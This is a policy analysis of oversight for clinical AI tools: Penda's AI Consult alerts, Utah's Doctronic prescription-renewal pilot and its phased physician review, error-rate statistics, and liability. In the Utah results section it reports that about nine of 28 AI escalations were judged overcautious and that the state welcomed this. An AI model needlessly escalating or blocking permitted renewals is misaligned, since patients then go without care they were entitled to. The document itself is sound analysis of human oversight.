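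The tool reduced errors much less in its first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, a change that could be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, had respected clinicians coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. Over the study, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed around 40% among clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show.

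The colours were informative but far from reliable. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% that ended in yellow, and 34% that ended in green, so a clinician could not safely take green as an all-clear. The error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% whatever the colour.

AI Consult may also lose some independence because it reads the clinician's notes. It ran on GPT-4o, which lost the most accuracy after misleading input in Lopez and colleagues' simulations. But AI Consult looks for errors rather than giving an independent diagnosis, so the loss may be smaller.

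### Effects on Penda's patients

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

In a later, more careful test of patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

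After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic accounting for 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely.

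Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Fourteen days may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says she would have sent an infant home if the tool had not helped her catch a sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but a child sent home with an undetected defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks.

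### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts because they see too many. Penda's tool was designed to interrupt only for serious problems, but the first check produced a red alert in 45% of visits with the tool at the start of the study and 35% at the end. At those rates, a clinician who sees 30 patients a day would get a red alert in 10 to 14 visits.

In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. False alarms explain little of this failure to follow the advice fully, because the experts considered 92% of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason for its modest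 results.

Some alerts come too late to be useful. Penda at first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Alerts can also be too strict. In early tests, red alerts appeared so often for missing details of the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold.

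A hospital shouldn't aim for clinicians to obey every alert. The experts rated 4.2% of the red-alert outputs as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Penda showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That improved the response to good alerts but could also push clinicians to accept bad ones. A fairer measure would credit clinicians for rejecting an alert that reviewers later found wrong.

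The evidence supports checks that run in the background for a short list of errors that are serious and easy to define, such as raising insulin in a patient with worsening kidney function. Open questions, such as what else could explain a patient's symptoms, can wait until the clinician asks.

### A sequence for one consultation

The following sequence combines these choices. None of the trials above tested all of the steps together.

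| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The clinician assesses the patient and checks that the AI has the key facts. | Reasoning |
| 2. The clinician records a plan where the AI can't read it. | Partly a trial: with written cases, answering first and then seeing AI beat conventional resources, but not AI-first. Hiding the plan rests on simulations of models. |
| 3. The AI answers from the facts alone. | Simulations of models |
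| 4. The screen shows both answers, the AI's accuracy, a tested confidence signal and any missing facts. | A randomised trial with written cases for the accuracy figure and signal together; reasoning for the rest |
| 5. The clinician looks up the facts behind any difference, decides, and notes what settled it. | Reasoning |
| 6. A background check reads the order and interrupts only if serious harm is likely. | Randomised studies in clinics: better-rated notes and plans, but no significant effect on patients' recovery |

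The sequence takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who followed the clinician-first instructions spent about a minute and a half longer per case than those in the AI-first group. A hospital could keep all six steps for decisions that risk serious harm and use only the background check for routine ones. In an emergency, the clinician should skip the written plan.

For the insulin patient, the doctor plans to give 20 units and the AI's answer is 24. The screen shows the difference and that the AI had no recent kidney result. The doctor finds the result in the laboratory system, sees that the kidneys are failing, and keeps the dose at 20. If the doctor orders 24 units anyway, the background check can still stop the dose, provided it can read the laboratory system.

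## When to stop reviewing every case

As an AI system improves, reviewers find fewer errors for the time they spend, and eventually someone will suggest checking fewer cases. The hospital then needs to know how many cases the system must handle well before reviewers check fewer, and what should make them go back to checking every case.

### From full review to sampling

A system can move in stages from full review to acting alone. The right-hand column lists the evidence a hospital could reasonably ask for before each stage.

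| Stage | What clinicians review | Evidence needed to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow use | Outputs that the software records but hides from the people giving care | Good results on past cases |
| Prior review of all cases | Every output, before anyone acts on it | Shadow results that compare well with clinicians' own decisions |
| Later review of all cases | Every output, soon after someone has acted on it | A long run without serious errors, reviewers who have proved that they notice planted ones, and time to correct a mistake before it does harm |
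| Sampling | A random share of outputs | A much longer run, and follow-up of what happened to the patients |
| Autonomous action | No routine cases, though the institution still monitors results | Outcome data good enough to reveal harm without anyone reading cases |

Ending prior review is the biggest step, because after that a mistake reaches the patient before a clinician sees it. If the system wrongly renews a blood pressure tablet, a doctor who reads the case the next morning can phone the patient, who has probably taken one extra pill. For a wrong insulin dose, review the next morning is too late, so a hospital might never end prior review of insulin doses unless a clinician sets the dosing rules in advance, as with UpDoc.

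Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, define three levels by what the AI may do. At the first, it only detects problems and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations, and people review all of them. At the third, it may act directly, but only in clearly defined uses and under continued supervision. They argue that the AI's role must be extended only when accumulated evidence and the results of actual reviews justify it.

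### How the Utah pilot works

Utah is applying a version of these stages to prescription renewals. The state and a company called Doctronic announced the pilot in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

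1. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label, and the software checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
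4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due.
5. The AI either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

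The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and diabetes. It excludes controlled substances and injectables such as insulin, and the AI may not start a drug or change a dose.

The agreement sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
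- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing threshold. The state has said the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase. Without a threshold, the state and the company could disagree in good faith about whether it has done so.

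### The waiver and who oversees it

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of Utah's commerce department, runs the pilot with the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The AI office can't waive a rule on its own, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the agency that regulates the field has to join the agreement.

The licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, or against any provider whose name appears on a renewal and who relied on the AI without dealing with the patient. In the later phases, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a physician who has not seen the case and may never see it. Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

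Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, which is less secure than having federal authorisation.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The director of the AI office explained the pilot at the board's March meeting, but on 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked in a letter for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the 14 members signed. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep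 refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the data. This is a fair answer for the first phase, but the board's objection matters more for the later phases, when patients will receive the drug before any physician review.

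In May, the AI office took up one of the critics' concerns, the lack of health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney function or blood pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) decided against making access to the patient's record compulsory, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and ask those who decline why.

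The memo's main justification, that the list of drugs already leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring, is only partly true. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself calls kidney tests relevant. The memo also proposes requiring current laboratory results, screening questions about bleeding before every refill, and a physician visit at about 90 days for two blood thinners on the list, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for clopidogrel, which prevents clots in a different way. It would remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

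The memo also compares the pilot with existing practice in Utah, where pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation and see only the dispensing record. But a pharmacist has the patient at the counter and may know them, and the memo concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease. The emergency rule also weakens the case for the pilot a little, because patients who run out of tablets already have another way to get them.

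### First results

In May the state published results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 72 and escalated 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other six. They considered about nine of the 28 escalations overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI office wrote in the published data sheet that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

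Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a higher figure. A second physician reviewed the case when the first asked for more information, and at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first approved. If a second physician had questioned 5% of those, both would have accepted only 86% of the AI's recommendations. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so neither figure measures how often the AI failed to ask about something important.

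The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the state reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI, and it rated none of those it reported above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

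In August the pilot was still in its first phase, and a doctor had approved every renewal up to then, although headlines have described it as renewal "without a doctor", as does *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The agreement's 12 months ended in late October. It allows one extension of up to a year, and it is unclear whether Doctronic has obtained one. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included the pilot among the four it described. By then, two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's programme.

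One of the four, Nolla Health's AI, goes beyond renewals and may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

### What 250 clean cases show

Suppose that physicians review the first 250 cases and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up yet. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

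(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate after a clean run.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors | Serious errors this would allow per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
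| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Utah's first phase can therefore rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.2%, or one in 83 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, physicians would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

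A single serious error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. After one error in 250 cases, the limit would be 1.9%, and bringing it back to 1.2% would take about 395 cases in total, with no further error.

Accounts differ on how much evidence the second phase will add. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases. If both phases are clean, the limit would fall to 0.24% with the full review or about 0.86% with the 10% sample. The state should settle which applies before the second phase begins.

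### What the rule assumes

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a share *c* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *c*). After 250 clean cases, the limit would be 1.4% with the 83% catch rate from the intensive care simulation, and 2.6% with the 45.5% that very experienced radiologists achieved when the advice was wrong. The hospital also has to follow patients to find errors that reviewers can't see at the time, such as a blood thinner that looks appropriate on the day but causes a bleed three weeks later.

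The reviewed cases also have to resemble the ones that come later. Doctronic's founders hope to add more drugs and have said they can tune the system to approve more requests. Either change would make the earlier cases weaker evidence. The patients who sign up first may be healthier or more careful than those who follow.

The cases a hospital counts before it stops reviewing every one should be independent of each other. Doctronic reports that many patients return almost at once for a second or third prescription. The agreement counts patients rather than renewals, which is sensible because three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than three for different patients. The same gap in the one patient's history could affect all three renewals.

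The overall limit can be low even if one drug is dangerous. With 250 patients and 190 drugs, there are between one and two patients per drug on average. If three patients took flecainide and all three cases went well, the upper limit for flecainide would still be 63%. (With so few cases the exact formula is needed, since 3/*n* would give 100%.) A hospital should therefore group drugs by how much harm an error could cause and count clean cases separately for each group.

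Finally, the hospital has to decide in advance what counts as a serious error and how many cases to review. Otherwise it can reclassify an awkward case as minor, or stop counting just before the next error.

### Sampling after release

A 5% or 10% sample is a weak safeguard against rare errors. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, or two a month.

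| Share sampled | Chance of sampling at least one error in a month | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 92% |

Even if the hospital reviewed a 10% sample, it would probably go several months without seeing an error, and by then several patients would have received a wrong renewal. The reviewer would also have to recognise the error.

Sampling works much better for common problems and for gradual changes. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend concentrating checks on findings where an error would do the most harm. A hospital could review every renewal of a blood thinner and 5% of renewals for allergy tablets, as long as it picks the 5% at random and calculates the two error rates separately. It should also sample the requests that the AI refused or escalated, since going without a needed drug can also harm a patient.

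### Approval, licensing or monitoring

Many physicians want to require a clinician's approval for every prescription permanently. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the Utah Medical Board that a refill request may be the moment when someone notices a worsening condition. It also argues that agreement between the AI and reviewing physicians does not by itself establish safety, and the figures from Utah support that. Permanent approval is harder to justify if the approving doctor barely looks, and the state's memo describes ordinary refill queues in which a covering clinician gives each request only limited review. The national federation of state medical boards said at the board's June meeting that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

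Another proposal is to license AI by tested competence, as states license doctors. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a licensing framework in JAMA in 2026, and the FDA cites it in its August discussion paper. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that AI functioning like a clinician needs a common standard of readiness for practice.

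In the FDA's own version, as Innolitics describes it, manufacturers would first run many tests on the finished product, including whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its task and adjusts doses for kidney function. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count against it. Manufacturers would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways: on past patient data, in shadow use, with actors, through clinicians' judgement of actual cases, or in a prospective study. The passing standard could be a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*.

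Testing on this scale could partly solve the problem of getting enough cases. A manufacturer can run 30,000 simulated requests long before physicians could review 30,000 patients, and if the test found no errors, it would rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on similar requests. But the test wouldn't show what happens when a patient forgets to mention a drug. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because a doctor who passes an exam despite a gap in their knowledge endangers only their own patients, while a model with the same gap repeats the error wherever it is used. A vendor can also replace the model overnight, so a licence would have to apply to a particular version and a particular task.

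The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It mentions repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift. Innolitics, which advises device makers who would save money under this approach, strongly favours it. The firm argues that a study before release covers only one version of a product, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is right about unpredicted failures, but the sampling figures above show that monitoring is slow to find rare ones.

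Delay can also harm patients. The state's memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Neither figure shows how many people faster renewals would help.

The three approaches can each apply to different drugs. Tested competence is a reasonable condition for starting prior review. For allergy tablets, where errors are easy to reverse and seldom serious, a hospital could then move to monitoring after a few hundred clean cases. For apixaban, it should keep requiring a clinician's approval until thousands of cases and the patients' outcomes support a change. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny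 than the tool first received. Approving drugs group by group would make such changes easier to notice.

### Returning to full review

The Utah agreement lets the state end the pilot but names no event that would send it back a phase. A hospital should write such a list before it relaxes review, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. Any of these should restore prior review, for the affected drugs or for all of them:

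- A patient suffers serious harm, or narrowly escapes it, and the system's advice may have contributed.
- The vendor changes the underlying model, the instructions it follows or the threshold for escalation.
- The hospital adds a drug, a language or a new group of patients.
- A source of data fails, such as the pharmacy records or the laboratory feed.
- Reviewers miss too many planted errors, or fall so far behind that they can no longer correct a mistake in time.
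- The rate of approvals, escalations or disagreements moves outside limits set in advance.

Limits need to allow for chance. If physicians normally disagree with 9% of renewals, a monthly sample of 200 will contain about 18 disagreements, and it will exceed 26 by chance in only about one month in 50. A sudden fall to five is also worth investigating, because the reviewers may have stopped reading carefully.

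Changes to the model are the hardest to notice, because its supplier may not announce them. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of test cases every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. After a confirmed change, the count of clean cases should restart at zero. If the new version passes the same tests, the hospital could accept a shorter run of clean cases for low-risk drugs, but it would be relying on the tests in place of the cases it no longer reviews.

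## Recording who is responsible and checking it in use

A rule that restores full review after a model change works only if someone is assigned to watch for the change and enough reviewers are on duty that week. A hospital should therefore record who holds each role for each tool and who covers when that person is away.

### A role table for three tools

The table below gives untested examples of how responsibility could be assigned for an insulin app like UpDoc, a tool that suggests fluid and noradrenaline doses for patients with sepsis, and an assistant that lists possible diagnoses.

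| | Insulin adviser for patients | Sepsis dosing tool for trainees | Diagnostic assistant for consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Patients whose clinician has set up a dosing plan | Trainees who have shown they can set these doses unaided, after recording their own plan | Consultants, for patients in their own specialty, after recording their own diagnosis |
| Who may act on the output | The patient, up to the plan's maximum dose | The trainee, for changes within the department's limit; larger changes need a consultant's agreement | The consultant who started it |
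| Who reviews it, and when | A diabetes nurse checks doses and readings weekly; the clinician who set the plan revises it after each new kidney test | The intensive care consultant, by phone before a larger change and on the next ward round for the rest | A second consultant, before any treatment that is hard to reverse; a colleague checks a random sample each month |
| Who takes escalated cases | The diabetes nurse on weekdays, the on-call doctor at other times | The consultant on call | A specialist in the suspected disease |
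| Who can switch it off | The patient or nurse, for that patient; the clinical safety officer, for everyone | Any doctor or nurse at the bedside, for that patient; the consultant in charge, for the unit | The consultant, for that patient; the head of department, for everyone |
| Who covers absence | A second nurse with access to the readings; if neither is available, the clinic pauses dose increases | A second consultant; if neither answers within ten minutes, the trainee follows the ordinary sepsis protocol without the tool | A covering consultant who has trained on the tool; otherwise the clinic runs without it |

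The consultants' tool has the least prior review, because requiring a second consultant for every case would take too much time. But very experienced doctors also followed wrong advice in the experiments, so the table still includes a second opinion for decisions such as major surgery.

Job titles are enough for a policy document, but the staff on duty need names and phone numbers. The hospital also has to give staff time for oversight. If 120 patients use the insulin adviser and each weekly check takes three minutes, the nurse who does the checks needs six hours a week.

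Cover for absence is easy to leave vague. A manager can test it by ringing the listed number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The hospital should date every version of the table and keep the old ones, so that an investigator can find out who held a role when something went wrong.

### The liability sink

A table that lists only clinicians leaves out the people who built the software, connected it to the laboratory system and decided how many cases each reviewer would get. Lawton and colleagues warn that companies may respond to the failures of AI recommendations by adding a clinician as the final checkpoint. That clinician can become a "liability sink", drawing liability away from people whose earlier decisions also contributed to the harm, as a heat sink draws heat away from another component.

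Suppose a consultant approves an insulin increase from 20 to 24 units for a patient with failing kidneys, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. The developer had left kidney function out of the software's inputs, the hospital's IT department had not put laboratory results on the review screen, and a manager had scheduled 60 reviews an hour. The order carries only the consultant's name, although the consultant could not change any of these things.

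The clinicians and actors in the Shared CAIRE simulations all agreed that the clinician would be liable if a patient came to harm. Their agreement is evidence of what people expect, but a court might decide otherwise. The expectation still matters because clinicians who think they will be blamed may override good advice or stop using the tool.

The MPS Foundation funded the project. The foundation belongs to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims and so has an interest in shifting liability away from them. The argument is still sound, because a clinician can't correct a fault they can't detect from the screen or the patient.

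### The case for keeping the clinician answerable

The treating clinician is usually the last person who can refuse a dose and the only one who can examine the patient before it is given. If the law excused everyone who used a tool as intended, clinicians would have less reason to check its advice, and automation bias already makes them check too little.

Patients might also find it harder to win compensation. To succeed against a doctor, a patient has to show that the care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. A claim against a developer may also require an expensive investigation of software that even the developer can't fully explain. The developer can also reasonably argue that it couldn't have known this patient had skipped dinner.

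These are good reasons to hold clinicians answerable for errors they could have found, but not for other errors, because the threat of a lawsuit can't help a consultant see a missing kidney result. It would be fairer to hold the consultant responsible for ignoring a result on the screen, the hospital for leaving the result off the screen or expecting 60 reviews an hour, and the developer for software that doesn't take kidney function into account. Courts would still have to divide the blame when several of these failures happened together, which can take years.

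Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, who imagined the junior doctor with the chest pain tool, argue for no-fault compensation instead. Under such a scheme, which New Zealand has had since 1974, patients don't have to prove whose mistake injured them. The hospital would need another way to find the cause and correct it.

### What doctors, hospitals and industry want

In October 2026, many provider groups commented on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association also called for risk-based oversight.

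Hospitals had made a similar case to the FDA a year earlier. The American Hospital Association's letter, AHA (2025), asked for standards, aimed at vendors and developers, for measuring and evaluating devices after deployment. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring because many hospitals lack the resources. A manufacturer can compare results across hundreds of hospitals, but it can't see that one hospital's night reviewer has stopped reading the notes, so part of the monitoring has to stay with the hospital.

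In late October the AMA published its own liability framework. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control, which is close to the liability sink argument. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses make one party to a contract cover another's losses, for example if a patient sues.

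In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors.

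The last proposal is the strongest, because a doctor who is not allowed to decline a tool lacks one of the main ways to avoid its mistakes. The scope of the general shield depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require physicians to check each recommendation against the record, a consultant who approves a dose in five seconds has not used the product as intended and should not be protected. The consultant might be protected if the instructions state only that the physician makes the final decision.

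AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed counting a qualified reviewer as a safeguard, which is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors. But a maker could then lower its product's risk rating by adding a clinician to the workflow, which is how a liability sink forms. The FDA could prevent this by counting review as a safeguard only if the share of errors it catches has been measured.

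The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead manufacturers to base their designs on the boundaries instead of the risk. It wants the FDA to weigh both the harm of sending people to hospital unnecessarily and the harm of failing to send those who need to go.

### Cases and statutes

The FDA can require makers to test and monitor their devices, but it doesn't decide who compensates an injured patient, which is mostly a matter of state law.

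One decided case supports the AMA's concern. In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in a case involving a death and a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A hospital should read its licences before it fills in a role table, because an entry naming the consultant as the decision-maker may help a vendor's defence if the contract also leaves the decision to the consultant.

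Martin Hilbert, a University of California, Davis professor who studies digital technology in society, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama ruling goes against that trend, and one state's decision doesn't bind the others.

Some statutes and federal rulings also affect who can be sued:

- A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't say how a developer and a hospital should split the damages.
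- The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Clearance, the route UpDoc took, generally gives the maker much less protection.
- The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent.
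- Britain's Consumer Protection Act dates from 1987, and it is unsettled whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under it.

### How the white paper's recommendations compare

Lawton and colleagues wrote for the British health service, where the law on software is less settled than it will be in the EU. Their seven recommendations overlap with the American proposals but would restrict the tools more:

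1. AI tools should give clinicians information and not recommendations. The AMA's proposals take for granted that tools will recommend treatments, and ask who should pay when a recommendation is wrong.
2. Governments should reform product liability before tools make recommendations. The AMA also wants new laws, but its shield would protect physicians directly, while product liability reform would make it easier to sue the maker.
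3. Companies should give clinicians the training and information they need to feel comfortable accepting responsibility. The AMA's demand for performance data is similar, though its aim is to reduce the physician's responsibility.
4. Clinicians shouldn't treat an AI tool as a senior colleague. The AMA deals with a related pressure by making organisations liable for tools they require.
5. Clinicians should use informed discretion about telling patients that they used AI. This conflicts with AHRQ's advice to tell patients and give them a choice.
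6. Companies should design tools with the people who will use them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants clinicians involved too, but in writing the FDA's risk criteria.
7. Tools should give clinicians neither too little information nor too much. A policy that the AMA adopted in June 2026 likewise asks for information that physicians can understand and evaluate.

The first recommendation would remove much of the problem, because a tool that only displays a kidney result can't recommend the wrong dose. But it would also rule out the insulin adviser and the sepsis tool in the role table. Giving up the insulin adviser seems too great a loss, since patients in the Stanford trial did much better with daily dose advice than with usual care. The second recommendation is more practical, and a hospital can carry out part of it on its own by refusing contracts that leave all the liability with its clinicians.

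### What to check for each group of users

A role table describes what should happen, so someone has to compare it with what happens in practice. The tool's log should record who started each recommendation and their grade, the facts the AI received, the software version, the output, any plan the user had recorded, what the user did, and who reviewed it and when. Shared logins make this record unreliable. If a trainee uses a computer on which a consultant is still logged in, the log will record the trainee's decision as the consultant's.

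Different users need different checks:

| Users | What to look for in the log | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Doses that differ from the advice; readings that differ from the meter's own memory; hours between an escalation and a reply | The patient doesn't trust the dose, misreports readings, or has nobody to turn to |
| Trainees | Recommendations requested before recording a plan; large dose changes without a call to a consultant | The trainee relies on the tool first, or is reluctant to phone |
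| Consultants | Use outside their specialty; changed diagnoses with no reason given; missing second reviews | The consultant has gone beyond the permission, or defers to the tool |

Overrides show whether a group ever disagrees with the tool, but the rates alone can mislead. The following figures for one quarter's use of the sepsis tool are invented:

| | Trainees | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations received | 600 | 200 |
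| Recommendations they overrode | 30 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| Unsafe test cases they stopped | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Safe test cases they stopped | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The consultants overrode the tool three times as often as the trainees. They may be better at spotting errors, but they may also treat harder patients, for whom the tool is wrong more often. Giving both groups the same planted test cases rules out the second explanation. For a bedside tool, the hospital should run these cases in a simulator or a training copy of the software. Here the consultants stopped more of the unsafe cases than the trainees did, but also more of the safe ones.

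Twenty cases per group are too few to show whether the two groups differ. If they were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 12 and 17 would still occur by chance in about one comparison in six. The hospital would need roughly 50 unsafe cases per group to have a good chance of confirming a difference of that size.

A clinic can test the insulin adviser in a similar way. A staff member uses a test account to report a dangerously low reading at nine in the evening, follows the app's instructions, and notes how long it takes to reach someone who can help. The on-call doctor should know that these tests happen.

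Near-miss reports add details that a log lacks, such as a nurse's doubts about a dose. But people report only a fraction of what they notice. Suppose reviewers examine the trainees' 30 overrides and find that the AI's advice was unsafe in 12. If staff filed three near-miss reports that quarter, at least nine near misses went unreported.

The hospital also has to check recommendations that trainees accepted. Suppose reviewers check 60 of the 570 accepted recommendations and find three unsafe ones, or 5%. That suggests about 28 unsafe acceptances in the quarter, so the trainees stopped only 12 of about 40 unsafe recommendations, half their rate in the test cases. The estimate is rough, because three in 60 is compatible with 6 to 79 unsafe acceptances.

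### Reviewing one failure step by step

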